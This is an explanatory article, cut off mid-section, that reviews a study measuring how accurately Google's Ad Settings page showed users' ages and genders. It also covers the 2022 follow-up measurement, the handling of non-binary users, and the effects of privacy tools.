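# How accurate were the ages and genders shown on Google's Ad Settings? The 2018 study by Michael Carl Tschantz and colleagues

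## What the page showed and how the study tested it

Ad Settings was a Google web page where people could see, and partly edit, the age range, gender and interests Google had assigned them for choosing ads. Google replaced it with My Ad Center in 2022. In *The Accuracy of the Demographic Inferences Shown on Google's Ad Settings*, Tschantz, Egelman and colleagues (2018) checked the ages and genders on the page against what survey participants said about themselves. They found that Google often showed no value, but that the values it did show were usually right.

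Earlier checks were informal. Bosch (2012), in *Does Google Accurately Guess Your Age and Gender?*, found correct results for four of sixteen colleagues at *Slate* magazine. Larson, in *I crawled my ad settings to see what Google really knows*, went through the 177 interests on her own page.

Michael Carl Tschantz, the first author, is a computer scientist who studies advertising systems without access to their code. He worked at the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley, as did his co-authors Serge Egelman, Jaeyoung Choi, Nicholas Weaver and Gerald Friedland. Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2014), in *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, had already examined the same Google page with AdFisher, a program that sends simulated users around the web and records the ads they get. But simulated users have no real age or gender, so checking Google's guesses requires real people.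 At FTC PrivacyCon (2016), a conference of the US Federal Trade Commission, Tschantz showed his own settings on the screen and said that Google had his age right and his gender wrong.

### How Google comes to hold an age and a gender

Google runs a very large ad network, which places ads on other companies' websites. Google's code on those sites reports visits back to the company, which links them using a cookie, a small file in the visitor's browser that holds an identifying number. Google explains in *Reach people of specific age and gender*, an old help page for advertisers, that this number identifies a browser on a particular computer, not a person. Google can then put the browser into a demographic category based on the sites it has visited.

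The help page gives the example of Sarah, who likes gardening. According to survey data, most readers of the gardening sites she visits are women, so Google may add her browser to the "female" category and show her ads from companies that want to reach women. A man with the same hobby could be placed in the same category. In 2012 Google still explained this reasoning to users. A writer at The Mary Sue (2012) clicked on the question mark beside "male" on her page and read, "we think you're interested in topics that mostly interest men."

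Google can also get ages and genders directly from users, who enter them when they set up an account or a profile. Some other sites, such as social networks, may pass on what their members have entered. On a help page archived on 6 November 2014, Google listed the user's Google profile, including activity on YouTube and on Google+, then its social network, among the things it used to choose ads.

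For many people Google has no age or gender from any of these routes, so blanks on Ad Settings are to be expected. Google puts these people in an "Unknown" category, which advertisers can include or exclude. It includes the category by default and warns advertisers that excluding it may keep a substantial number of people from seeing their ads. Practical Ecommerce's *Using Demographic Targeting in AdWords* describes one advertiser for whom about 40 percent of searchers were unknown on both age and gender. A Google representative said this was better than most accounts, where the figure was typically about half.

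### Two columns, two kinds of evidence

Participants saw a table with two columns. The left column, "Ads on Google", covered ads on Google's own services (Search, Gmail, YouTube and Maps). The right column covered ads that Google placed on other companies' sites. Each column had its own gender and age range, which could differ between columns. In the screenshot Tschantz and colleagues reproduce, the gender is "Unknown" on the left and "Male" on the right, while the age is 25–34 in both. Other rows covered languages, interests, blocked advertisers and opt-outs.

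In the left column, the small print under both gender and age points to the user's Google Profile. In the right column, it consists of an "Edit" link and the explanation "Based on the websites you've visited".

The right-hand entry (the across-the-web value) is a better test of inference than the left-hand entry (the Google-services value), because the Google-services value may be what the user once typed into a form. In *Who does the Internet think you are?*, a talk to fellow librarians, Davis (2015) showed her own logged-in page and explained that Google knew her gender and age because she had volunteered them for a Google+ profile. A correct age for such a user is no evidence that Google can work out anybody's age from their behaviour.

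It is not a clean test, though. According to Google's help page for advertisers, its demographic categories in general may draw on profile data and data from other sites as well as browsing. Users could also correct the right-hand column by hand, and Tschantz and colleagues did not report how many had done so. The values least affected by these problems are probably the across-the-web ones for people who were not logged in to a Google account, since there was no logged-in account to copy from. This is one reason the researchers report logged-in and logged-out participants separately throughout. "Displayed inference" is still a convenient name for any age range or gender on the page, although some of these values were probably copied rather than inferred.

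Google makes a similar division today. In *About demographic targeting*, its current explanation for advertisers, Google says that it may take demographics from signed-in users' account settings and sometimes estimates them from activity. The estimates are based mainly on activity on Google's properties for ads on its own sites and apps, and mainly on activity on third-party sites and apps for ads elsewhere.

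### The survey

The researchers recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace where people do small tasks for pay, and offered to pay 500 of them. An ethics board approved the study. The survey collected three kinds of data.

Participants first answered questions about themselves and the computer they were using. They gave their age and gender, and said whether anyone else had used the computer in the past week, when they had last cleared their cookies, and whether they were in private browsing mode. They also said which privacy tools they used (software or settings that limit tracking, such as ad blockers). Finally, they rated their concern about online tracking on a five-point scale and said whether an accurate or an inaccurate profile of them would worry them more.

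Next, participants had to submit the contents of their Ad Settings page. The survey showed them a screenshot of what the page looked like, with instructions for copying its main text and pasting it into a web form. Scripts then extracted the ages and genders, whether the person was logged in, and whether they had opted out of Google's interest-based ads. This method gave the researchers the text that Google displayed to each person in that browser on that day, so they did not have to rely on participants to read and report it correctly.

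The third part needed no effort from participants. The survey page contained a hidden frame that made the participant's browser visit the researchers' server. The server tested whether the browser blocked first-party cookies (those set by the site a person is visiting), third-party cookies (those set by other companies with content on that site) or the cookies of Google Analytics, Google's tool for measuring web traffic. It also checked for the Do Not Track header, a signal by which a browser asks sites not to track its user. The researchers could therefore compare what participants said about some of their privacy settings with what the server detected.

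Of the 558 workers who started the survey, 501 finished it. The researchers dropped 13 who had not correctly supplied a copy of the page and 3 who had not given their own gender and age. They also dropped 4 whose browsers had cookies disabled, because Google had shown those people only a message that it had no inferences for them. This left 481 participants. The number in the abstract is 501, but every result is based on the 481 or some part of them. Tschantz and colleagues dropped the last 4 for simplicity. They acknowledge that these 4 could also be counted as people for whom Google declined to guess, and with so few it makes almost no difference.

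Of the 481 participants, 397 were logged in to a Google account and 84 were not. Only 26 had opted out of personalised ads on Google's own services, and only 14 had opted out of Google's personalised ads across the web. For the statistical tests on habits and privacy tools, the researchers split the responses into an earlier and a later group.

### When the survey took place

Tschantz and colleagues give two dates for the study. They write in the results section that the 558 workers started the survey on 29 October 2014, but in the introduction they describe a screenshot of Ad Settings as coming "from 2016, when we conducted this study". The publication history does not show which date is right. They published a first version in 2016 as a technical report of the International Computer Science Institute, and the final paper in 2018 at the Workshop on Privacy in the Electronic Society. Reitinger,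 Wen and colleagues, who later made a similar comparison with new participants, date the earlier data to 2016 in *Analysis of Google Ads Settings Over Time* (2023).

The layout of the page suggests that 2014 is right. On 4 August 2015, Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Redesigns Ad Settings Page* reported a new design with separate sections for signed-in and signed-out ads. Search Engine Land's *Google Updates User Ads Settings When Signed In Or Out* covered the same change and dated the previous major overhaul to 2013. It reported that signed-out visitors saw two options after the redesign, both for opting in or out of ad targeting.

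The study's material seems to come from the older page. The first author's screenshot, taken while logged in, shows the division between Google's own services and the rest of the web. Some of the 84 logged-out participants also pasted in pages showing an age or a gender, which would be hard to explain if signed-out visitors already had only the two opt-out choices. The paper's reference list contains another small clue, a note that the authors consulted one online manuscript on 22 November 2014, a few weeks after the earlier of the two dates.

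The survey most likely ran in October 2014, and "2016" is probably a mistake taken from the year of the technical report. The evidence is not conclusive, because neither news item rules out that Google introduced the new design gradually and some users kept the old one for a while. If the survey did run in 2014, the results describe Google's system almost four years before the workshop paper appeared, and about eight years before the late-2022 data of Reitinger and colleagues.

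### Who answered, and whether to believe them

The study had 481 participants, 287 men and 194 women. The sample was young, with 227 participants between 25 and 34 and 413 (86 percent) under 45. Only 11 were 65 or older, so the study provides very little evidence about Google's accuracy for older people.

Mechanical Turk workers also differ from the public in ways that bear directly on tracking. Kang, Brown and colleagues (2014), in *Privacy Attitudes of Mechanical Turk Workers and the U.S. Public*, compared the two groups a few months before Tschantz and colleagues probably ran their survey. The American workers were younger and better educated, had more privacy concerns and were more likely to hide information about themselves. However, Tang, Birrell and Lerner (2022), in *Replication*, summarise a study with data from 2013 to 2017 that found workers' answers about privacy and security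 broadly representative of Americans who were under 50 or had some college education. Their own survey found that the quality of answers had since fallen, but they trace the platform's serious trouble with bots only to about March 2018, well after the survey by Tschantz and colleagues.

Even if workers' answers are representative, their browsing may not be, and Google bases its guesses on browsing. Tschantz and colleagues note that workers may visit unusually many pages unrelated to their own demographics because their tasks send them there. They may also use more privacy tools than other people, since they spend so much time in their browsers. Either habit would make Google look less accurate in this sample than it would among ordinary users. But someone who works in a browser all day also gives Google more data, so the net effect is unclear.

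The study treats participants' statements about who they are and which privacy tools they use as true. The statements about tools are less reliable, because many of these tools are obscure and a shared browser may run one without the respondent's knowledge. The server's tests partly check these statements, but network failures could make the test results wrong too.

Age and gender are easier questions, but people do not always answer them honestly. In *Incorporating Worker Perspectives into MTurk Annotation Practices for NLP* (2023), a survey of Mechanical Turk workers, respondents reported frequently lying on demographic questions. It is possible to work out which way this would push the results. Suppose that Google displays the correct gender for a share *p* of people, and that a share *q* of participants give the wrong gender in the survey, independently of what Google displays. With two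 genders, the measured accuracy is

*p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q* = *p* − *q*(2*p* − 1).

The measured accuracy is lower than the true accuracy, *p*, whenever Google is right more than half the time. If Google were right for 90 percent of people and 5 percent of participants lied, the survey would show 86 percent. For age the drop would be slightly larger, because there are six ranges and a false answer will seldom match a wrong guess. So random lying makes Google look less accurate than it is. But if a participant gave the same false age to Google and to the researchers, the study would count that as a success for Google.

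## How often the displayed age and gender were right

Tschantz and colleagues classed each age and gender entry on a participant's page as right, wrong or skipped. An entry was skipped if the page showed "Unknown" or "N/A" instead of a value. They tallied the results separately for the 397 logged-in and the 84 logged-out participants.

| Value | Participants | Right | Wrong | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
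| Gender, Google services | Logged in | 66% | 5% | 29% |
| Gender, across the web | Logged in | 74% | 8% | 18% |
| Age, Google services | Logged in | 67% | 9% | 24% |
| Age, across the web | Logged in | 65% | 16% | 18% |
| Gender and age, Google services | Logged out | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Gender, across the web | Logged out | 21% | 5% | 74% |
| Age, across the web | Logged out | 11% | 11% | 79% |

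Because of rounding, some rows do not add up to exactly 100.

Blanks outnumbered wrong values in every row, though only narrowly for logged-in participants' ages across the web. Blanks were much more common for logged-out participants. Google showed them no age or gender for its own services, where the page relied on Google profiles, and left roughly three quarters of their ages and genders blank across the web.

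For logged-in participants, Google filled in the across-the-web column more often than the Google-services column, but it also made more mistakes there. It got 16 percent of ages wrong across the web and 9 percent on its own services. One would expect this if many Google-services values were what users had typed into a profile.

### Three measures of accuracy

Google's accuracy depends on whether cases where it made no guess count as errors. Tschantz and colleagues point this out for logged-out participants on Google's own services. Google got 0 percent of them right, but it had not tried to guess, so one could call it very inaccurate or say there was no accuracy to evaluate.

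Three measures keep these questions apart:

- **Share right** is the number of correct values divided by all participants. A blank counts against Google.
- **Coverage** is the number of participants for whom the page showed a value, divided by all participants.
- **Accuracy when shown** is the number of correct values divided by the number of values shown. Blanks do not count.

The share of all results that were right equals coverage multiplied by the accuracy of the results that were shown. The paper gives only the percentages right, wrong and skipped, but its tables contain enough data to calculate the other measures.

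Across the web, Google showed the right gender for 74 percent of logged-in participants and the wrong one for 8 percent, so its coverage, the share for whom it showed any gender, was 82 percent. Its accuracy when it showed a gender was 74 ÷ 82, or about 90 percent.

By the same calculation, the gender shown for Google services was right about 93 percent of the time (66 ÷ 71). The age shown was right about 88 percent of the time for Google services (67 ÷ 76) and about 80 percent across the web (65 ÷ 81). Rounding in the published percentages could shift these results by about one percentage point. Sampling error is larger, roughly three to four points either way for the across-the-web values.

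There were so few logged-out participants that counts are more useful than percentages. Google showed 22 of the 84 participants a gender for ads across the web and got 18 right (82 percent). It showed 18 participants an age and got 9 right.

Google might have been less accurate if it had displayed an age and gender for everyone, since it presumably left blanks where it had the least information. If it had filled in the across-the-web gender for every logged-in participant, its accuracy would have been between 74 percent (every extra guess wrong) and 92 percent (every extra guess right).

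Missing labels also matter to advertisers. Corpus and Koenecke (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, worked with a state government agency that wanted its Google Search ads for small-business services to reach women and men equally. An advertiser can correct an imbalance by running separate campaigns for each gender, but those campaigns miss anyone Google has not labelled. Google does not let advertisers target the "unknown" group alone, so the researchers also ran campaigns for "female and unknown" and "male and unknown" users. They cite research suggesting that people without labels are more likely to have a small online footprint, which is associated with low socioeconomic status. An advertiser who relies on the labels may therefore miss poorer people more often, even if the labels are accurate.

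### Comparison with guessing

Tschantz and colleagues write in their abstract that when Google shows an inference, "it is typically correct". One way to test this is to compare Google's accuracy with that of guessing the same answer for everyone.

For logged-in participants, the values Google showed were much more accurate than always guessing the most common gender or age range. They were right 90 to 93 percent of the time for gender and 80 to 88 percent for age. Of the 397 participants, 238 were men, so always guessing "male" would be right 60 percent of the time. Always guessing 25–34, the most common age range, would be right 47 percent of the time. Google's advantage shrinks if blanks count as wrong. By that measure, Google was right about gender for 66 percent of participants on its own services, only slightly better than the 60 percent from always guessing "male".

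For logged-out participants, the gender Google displayed was right more often than a guess would have been. Of the 84 participants, 49 were men, so always guessing "male" would have been right 58 percent of the time. Google displayed a gender for 22 of them and was right for 18, or 82 percent. The paper's separate tables for women and men show that these 22 were 11 women and 11 men, and that Google was right about 9 of each, while always guessing "male" would have been right for only 11 of the 22. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because someone with a 58 percent chance of being right each time would get 18 or more out of 22 only about 2 percent of the time.

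For age, however, "typically correct" is not a fair description. The ages Google displayed were right 50 percent of the time. Always guessing 25 to 34 would have been right 49 percent of the time, because 41 of the 84 logged-out participants were in that range.

However, Google got 9 right out of only 18 cases. The 95 percent confidence interval for its accuracy runs from about 26 to 74 percent, so it could have been much worse or much better than the constant guess. It would have needed about 13 right for luck to be an unlikely explanation for beating that guess.

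The constant guess works only because the sample was so young. Someone picking one of the six age ranges at random would expect to get 3 of the 18 right, and would get 9 or more right about once in 900 tries. Google showed the most common range, 25–34, to only 8 of the 18 people and was right about 5 of them. So its ages for logged-out people probably contained some information, but there is no evidence that they were more useful than knowing that many Mechanical Turk workers are around thirty.

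Data brokers build profiles of consumers and sell them to marketers. Their demographic labels can be less accurate than a coin flip, according to Corpus and Koenecke, who cite two audits. One of these, *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling And Audience Delivery?* (Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield, 2019), tested more than 90 audiences from 19 brokers.

### The 2022 measurement

Reitinger and colleagues made a similar comparison in late 2022. They used Prolific, another platform for paid online studies, to recruit American adults who regularly used the Chrome browser. For a week, participants used a browser extension that fetched a copy of their Google settings page after every fifth web page they visited. This produced 46,457 copies, whereas the earlier study had one per person.

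The comparison was a by-product of a larger project on how people react when they see how companies track them. In *What Does It Mean to Be Creepy?*, Reitinger, Wen and colleagues describe the full design. They asked participants to turn off ad blockers and avoid private browsing during the week, but did not enforce this. They also note that people willing to install such an extension may care less about privacy than average.

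Of the 223 people who finished the study, the researchers removed 23 who had visited fewer than 100 pages and 42 for whom they had no data from the settings page, which left 158.

Google showed a gender for 97 percent of the 158 people. Two people saw "Male" at some times and "Female" at others, and the researchers left them out. Of the remaining 152, Google got 145 right, or 95 percent. Google showed an age for 92 percent of the 158 people and got 129 of 145 right, or 89 percent.

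Google showed the wrong age in 16 cases, and in 12 of them the age was too high. Half of the errors were for people aged 18 to 24. Of the 29 people in that group, Google showed the right age for 21 and too high an age for the other 8. Some of those 8 may have exaggerated their age when they opened an account as children, but the study did not test this.

### Had Google become more accurate?

Reitinger and colleagues compare two different measures when they write that their accuracy is "much higher than previously reported". Their own figures of 95 and 89 percent count only the cases where an age or gender was shown. They describe the study by Tschantz and colleagues as finding that predicted age and gender "were never more than around 75% accurate", but that figure counts every blank as a failure. It matches the highest figure in the "right" column of the earlier results, 74 percent.

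The table below gives the results of both studies on all three measures. The rows for 2014 cover only logged-in participants, because the 2022 study could collect data only from logged-in users.

| Value | Coverage | Accuracy when shown | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender, 2014, Google services | 71% | 93% | 66% |
| Gender, 2014, across the web | 82% | 90% | 74% |
| Gender, 2022 | 97% | 95% | 92% |
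| Age, 2014, Google services | 76% | 88% | 67% |
| Age, 2014, across the web | 82% | 80% | 65% |
| Age, 2022 | 92% | 89% | 82% |

By 2022 the page had a single list of attributes instead of two columns, so it is unclear which of the earlier values is the better comparison. Compared with the Google-services values, the accuracy of displayed values barely changed for age (88 to 89 percent) and rose slightly for gender (93 to 95 percent), so nearly all of the gain came from coverage. Compared with the across-the-web values, most of the gain for gender again came from coverage, while the gain for age came about equally from coverage and better accuracy.

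The gain in coverage comes partly from how the researchers chose their sample. The extension could read the settings only if the participant was signed in and had personalised ads turned on, and it gave people instructions for signing in. The analysis then left out the 42 people without data, whereas Tschantz and colleagues kept people who were logged out or had opted out and counted their blanks as skipped. Copying the settings repeatedly over a week also gave Google more chances to show a value than a single copy did.

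A rough correction is to add the 42 people back, counted as skipped, and compare the resulting 200 participants with all 481 in the earlier study, logged in or not. Coverage then rises only from 72 to 77 percent for gender and from 71 to about 73 percent for age, using the earlier study's across-the-web values. The share right rises from 65 to about 73 percent for gender and from 56 to about 65 percent for age. By this estimate, Google improved, but by much less than a jump from 75 to over 90 percent would suggest. Most of the improvement for age is in accuracy when shown, while the improvement for gender comes about equally from coverage and accuracy when shown.

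All the people with data in 2022 were signed in, and many had probably given Google their date of birth, so even this improvement does not show that Google had become better at working out ages from browsing. Reitinger and colleagues acknowledge that their smaller sample, differences between the surveys and changes in Google's methods could each explain part of the difference. They do not mention that the two studies used different measures.

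### Non-binary users

The analysis by Tschantz and colleagues includes only women and men, and they do not report whether their questionnaire offered any other answer. In the 2022 study, Google displayed a gender for four non-binary people and was wrong for all of them. Among women and men with a displayed gender, it was right for 145 of 148, or 98 percent. Comparing that figure with the earlier study is fairer and makes the improvement for gender a little larger.

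Google could not have got these four right, because it has no correct label for them. Its help page for advertisers, *Demographic targeting in Smart campaigns*, lists only "Female", "Male" and "Unknown". According to The Markup's *Google Has Been Allowing Advertisers to Exclude Nonbinary People from Seeing Job Ads* (2021), people setting up a Google account can also choose "rather not say" or write in their own gender. But a Google spokesperson told the outlet that people who do either end up in the advertisers' "unknown" category. A study like this one would therefore count non-binary people who tell Google their gender as skipped, and those whom Google labels male or female as wrongly labelled.

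The "unknown" label could also keep people from seeing ads for jobs, housing or credit. The Markup found that employers and landlords could tell Google not to show their ads to people of unknown gender, although Google already banned them from excluding men or women. Google identified about 100 advertisers that had excluded people of unknown gender from such ads, and promised to restrict the practice.

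Corpus and Koenecke write that Google's labels erase non-binary people, but they do not recommend adding more categories. They argue that more detailed gender labels would threaten users' privacy and expose non-binary people to more surveillance.

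## Whether age, habits or privacy tools made a difference

Tschantz and colleagues checked whether Google's accuracy varied with participants' age, gender, computer habits, attitudes to tracking and use of privacy tools. They found several differences, but none passed their final statistical test.

### Guarding against lucky findings

Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if luck alone would produce one at least that large less than 5 percent of the time. This standard becomes unreliable when researchers run many tests. Someone who runs 20 independent tests on data with no real differences has a 64 percent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting at least one significant result. *Ten common statistical mistakes to watch out for* (Makin and Orban de Xivry, 2019) mentions a brain scan of a dead salmon that showed significant activity until the researchers corrected for the number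 of tests.

The paper's tables cover 28 characteristics: gender, six age ranges, seven habits, four attitudes and ten measures of privacy tool use. For each characteristic, six results could vary, which were all four values for logged-in people and the two across-the-web values for logged-out people. That makes 168 possible comparisons, of which about eight would be significant by chance alone.

The researchers therefore split the 481 responses by time. They looked for associations in the first 289 (the exploratory set) using chi-squared tests, which compare the observed counts with those expected if the groups did not differ. They found nine significant associations. Two involved age, three clearing cookies, three the ad blocker AdBlock, and one using opt-out web pages.

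They then tested only these nine on the last 192 responses (the confirmation set), where a chance pattern from the first set would be unlikely to recur. Nine independent tests would still have a 37 percent chance of at least one false alarm, so they applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests. None of the nine results fell below the corrected threshold of 0.05 ÷ 9, or about 0.0056.

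Nine results is close to the number that chance would produce. But all seven that involved cookies, AdBlock or opt-outs pointed to lower accuracy, which looks less like chance. Many of the same people probably appear in more than one of those seven, though, so they are not independent pieces of evidence.

### Age and gender

The table shows the share right for logged-in participants in each age range.

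| Age | Participants | Gender, Google services | Gender, across the web | Age, Google services | Age, across the web |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 69 | 71% | 74% | 68% | 57% |
| 25–34 | 186 | 66% | 75% | 71% | 69% |
| 35–44 | 92 | 62% | 72% | 68% | 72% |
| 45–54 | 21 | 71% | 76% | 76% | 81% |
| 55–64 | 20 | 55% | 65% | 35% | 45% |
| 65+ | 9 | 78% | 78% | 11% | 11% |

Only two differences by age reached significance in the exploratory set, and both were small. One was in the across-the-web age for people aged 18 to 24, and the other was in the Google-services gender for those aged 35 to 44.

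The gaps are larger at the bottom of the table, where Google showed the right gender for seven of the nine people aged 65 or over but the right age for only one. It displayed "65+" to six logged-in people in each column, so five of those six had given a younger age in the survey. As in the 2022 study, false birth dates in Google accounts could explain some of these mismatches.

Tschantz and colleagues say that the result for the oldest group could be noise because the group was so small. But Google also did badly with the next-oldest group. On Google's own services, the age was right for 8 of the 29 people aged 55 or over and for 70 percent of the 368 younger ones. If age made no difference, a gap that large would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 tries. The real probability is higher, because the dividing line at 55 was chosen after looking at the results. In 2022 Reitinger and colleagues,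 who counted only people for whom Google showed an age, found the opposite pattern. Google did worst with the youngest group and was right about all 13 people aged 55 to 64.

The groups of logged-out people were very small. In the largest age difference the authors point to, the settings were right for two people out of eight (25 percent) in one group and one out of 17 (6 percent) in the other.

Google showed the right gender for similar shares of women and men. Across the web, for example, it was right for 75 percent of logged-in women and 73 percent of logged-in men. But the appendix tables imply that it mistook women for men more often than the reverse. On its own services, it was wrong about 14 of the 111 women (13 percent) and 5 of the 169 men (3 percent) for whom it showed a gender. Across the web, it was wrong about 21 of 140 women (15 percent) and 11 of 185 men (6 percent).

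Tschantz and colleagues did not test this difference. It comes only from a later reading of their tables, so it needs further research before it can count as a finding. It did not appear again in 2022, when Google was wrong about 2 of 92 women and 1 of 56 men.

### Habits and attitudes

Google did no worse on shared computers, even though several people's browsing mixes together on them. Among the 62 logged-in people who used a shared computer, the across-the-web gender was right for 77 percent and the age for 69 percent, both slightly above average.

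Clearing cookies made more of a difference, at least in the raw figures. Among logged-out people, Google showed the right gender for 3 of the 36 who had cleared their cookies that day or the day before, and for 15 of the other 48. The gap was smaller for logged-in people, as one would expect, because Google can recognise them from their accounts as soon as they sign in again.

People's attitudes to tracking and profiling made little difference to accuracy. The across-the-web gender was right for 71 percent of logged-in people who were concerned about tracking (4 or 5 on the five-point scale), compared with 74 percent overall. It was right for 77 percent of both those who would be more worried by an accurate profile and those who would be more worried by an inaccurate one. None of the differences by attitude was significant, even in the exploratory set.

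### Privacy tools

The next table shows the share of across-the-web values that were correct for people who cleared cookies or used various tools. Ghostery is a browser extension that blocks trackers, and NoScript is one that blocks the small programs that websites run in the browser.

| Group | Logged in | Gender right | Age right | Logged out | Gender right | Age right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
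| Everyone | 397 | 74% | 65% | 84 | 21% | 11% |
| Cleared cookies today or yesterday | 58 | 66% | 59% | 36 | 8% | 3% |
| Browser clears cookies on closing | 33 | 64% | 48% | 17 | 18% | 6% |
| AdBlock | 216 | 67% | 56% | 45 | 7% | 4% |
| Ghostery | 18 | 33% | 28% | 8 | 0% | 0% |
| NoScript | 12 | 75% | 58% | 10 | 0% | 0% |
| Used an opt-out web page | 82 | 61% | 57% | 20 | 30% | 15% |
| Do Not Track, reported | 100 | 68% | 65% | 34 | 18% | 6% |
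| Do Not Track, detected | 53 | 68% | 57% | 22 | 23% | 9% |
| Third-party cookies blocked, detected | 24 | 71% | 75% | 13 | 38% | 15% |

The zeros for Ghostery and NoScript could easily be due to chance, because Google was right about so few logged-out people. If each person had the average 21 percent chance of a correct gender, a group of eight would have none about 15 percent of the time. Accuracy was higher for logged-out people who blocked third-party cookies, but that was 5 people out of 13.

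It is also uncertain which participants used privacy tools. Of the logged-in participants, 100 said they had turned on Do Not Track, but the server detected the signal from only 53. Network failures can explain little of this gap, because the server missed only five logged-in people altogether. Another 80 said they did not know whether they had turned it on. Such errors mix users with non-users and would tend to hide any real difference between them.

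### The AdBlock gap

AdBlock had by far the most users of any tool in the survey, so its figures are the most informative. Among logged-out people, Google showed the right gender for 3 of the 45 AdBlock users (7 percent) and 15 of the other 39 (38 percent). Despite its size, this gap did not pass the final test.

Tschantz and colleagues do not report how many logged-out people were in the confirmation set, but a proportional share would be about 34, perhaps 18 with AdBlock and 16 without. If Google was right about 1 of the 18 and 6 of the 16, which is close to the rates in the full data, a chi-squared test would give a p-value of about 0.02. That would be significant in a single test, but it is well above the threshold of 0.0056 needed here. If the true rates were those in the full data, a confirmation set of this size would meet that threshold only about 30 percent of the time.

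Testing all 84 logged-out people together gives a much smaller probability, about 0.0004. But this would not confirm the pattern, because the 84 include the people in whom the researchers first noticed it. If chance made the pattern look strong in those people, it also lowered the probability for the whole group. Makin and Orban de Xivry use the term "circular analysis" for testing a pattern on the same data that suggested it.

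One could instead use all the data and correct for all 168 comparisons, which lowers the significance threshold to about 0.0003. The gap for logged-out people just misses this threshold, but the gap in age for logged-in people meets it. Across the web, Google showed the right age for 56 percent of logged-in AdBlock users and about 77 percent of other logged-in people. Chance alone would produce a gap this large less than once in 10,000 tries. The researchers did not plan this analysis, so the result still needs to be tested in a new study.

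So AdBlock may have had an effect despite the finding of "no significant association". As Makin and Orban de Xivry explain, a non-significant result can mean that there is no effect or that the study was too small to detect one. *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology* estimates that about 81 percent of psychology articles that discussed a non-significant effect may have confused the two.

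### Did the tools cause the difference?

Even a confirmed association would not show that AdBlock made Google less accurate. People who install it may also clear their cookies more often or browse differently. Tschantz and colleagues say they cannot establish cause from their data.

Google was less accurate about AdBlock users only across the web, where it relied on browsing. On its own services, it had the right gender for 66 percent of logged-in AdBlock users, the same share as for everyone. One would expect this pattern if AdBlock reduced accuracy by cutting off some of Google's browsing data.

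"Less accurate" may also be the wrong description. The paper gives only the share of each tool's users for whom Google was right, and a tool can lower that share by leading Google to show nothing, without causing any errors. This is mostly what happened with logged-out AdBlock users. Google showed a wrong gender to only 4 logged-out people in the whole study, so at least 38 of the 42 AdBlock users without a correct gender had a blank. Someone who wants Google to know less about them would probably count a blank as a success.

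Experiments can test cause directly because researchers can give identical simulated users different tools. Balebako, Leon and colleagues did this in November 2011 for *Measuring the Effectiveness of Privacy Tools for Limiting Behavioral Advertising*. Their automated browsers visited sites about topics such as weddings or European travel, then collected Google's text ads from news and general-interest sites. After visits to the wedding sites, words with the stem "wed" appeared in the ads 54 times with no tool and 48 times with Do Not Track, but never with opt-out cookies or with third-party cookies blocked. Ghostery removed all the Google text ads.

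However, fewer targeted ads do not necessarily mean less profiling. In *Who's Most Targeted and Does My New Adblocker Really Help*, Bertmar, Gerhardsen and colleagues (2021) ran 51 simulated users for three weeks. Four extensions cut the number of ads by 87 percent on average, but with AdBlock the personalised share of the remaining ads rose from 40 to 65 percent. When simulated users switched an extension off after two weeks, they saw more personalised ads than users without an extension had seen on the first day. Companies had apparently kept building profiles while the extension was on. Neither experiment measured whether the tools changed the age or gender that Google displayed.

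### A larger study of interest profiles

The nearest follow-up with real people is *Quantity vs. Quality*, by Bashir, Farooq and colleagues. In 2018 they recruited 138 Americans through Prolific and 82 students at a Pakistani university. All 220 installed a browser extension that copied their interest profiles from Google, Facebook and two data brokers, Oracle BlueKai and Nielsen eXelate. The extension also collected up to 100 days of browsing and Google search history.

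Bashir and colleagues measured the size of people's interest profiles, not the accuracy of ages and genders. Google listed an average of 42 interests per person and Facebook 524. Using a regression, which estimates how each habit relates to profile size while holding the others constant, they found almost no significant relationship between privacy habits and profile size. The number of ad-blocking extensions, the use of a VPN (which hides a user's internet address) and the frequency of clearing cookies made no significant difference on any platform. People who cleared their browsing history more often had slightly larger Google profiles, but the published table has about 60 coefficients, so a few weak results like this are likely to occur by chance.

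Do Not Track was the one strong exception. People who reported using it had about 47 percent fewer interests in their Google profiles, other things being equal. Google did not honour the signal, so it is very unlikely to have been the cause. Bashir and colleagues suggest that these people took another precaution that the survey did not ask about. The results for the two data brokers are less reliable, because their columns in the table are identical to the last decimal place, probably because of a printing error.

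The extension also showed participants 20 random interests from their Google, Facebook and eXelate profiles and asked whether they were really interested in them. Participants were strongly interested in only 27 percent, with similar results on each platform. Google was much more accurate about gender, but a person's gender seldom changes and is often already recorded, while an interest can come from a single search and soon fade.

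To see where the interests came from, the researchers sorted interests, visited sites and searches into the same set of categories and looked for matches. For the median participant, browsing history could account for 30 percent of the Google profile, search history for 41 percent, and the two together for 45 percent. Browsing history could account for at most 9 percent of the other companies' profiles.

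Bashir and colleagues suggest that the rest may come from older activity, mobile apps, email tracking or other browsers, though some apparent gaps may arise only because Google categorises websites differently than the researchers did. These sources could also explain why privacy habits mattered so little, since an ad blocker on a laptop doesn't stop tracking on a phone. The researchers offer further explanations: participants may have misreported their habits, extensions miss some trackers, and companies can recognise a browser by its technical settings even without cookies.

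## What the page did not reveal about profiling

Tschantz and colleagues acknowledge that they could not tell whether Google used the ages and genders on the page to choose ads. An entry can match what a participant said and still have no effect on the ads they see.

Google might show a user's correct age on Ad Settings but ignore it when choosing ads, or it might rely on a false one. Even if every entry were true and in use, the page could leave out other information that affected the ads. In their 2018 study, Tschantz and colleagues tested only whether the entries were true. The best evidence on whether Google used the entries and whether the page was complete comes from the AdFisher experiments that Datta, Tschantz and Datta ran in 2014.

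### Did Google use the gender on the page?

AdFisher started each simulated user in a browser with no history or cookies. It ran the users in batches of ten and randomly gave half of each batch one treatment and the other half another. All the users then collected Google's text ads from a news site, usually *The Times of India*. AdFisher used most of the data to train a classifier, a program that learned to predict a user's group from the ads, and tested it on the remaining users. If the predictions were right more often than chance would explain, the treatment had changed the ads.

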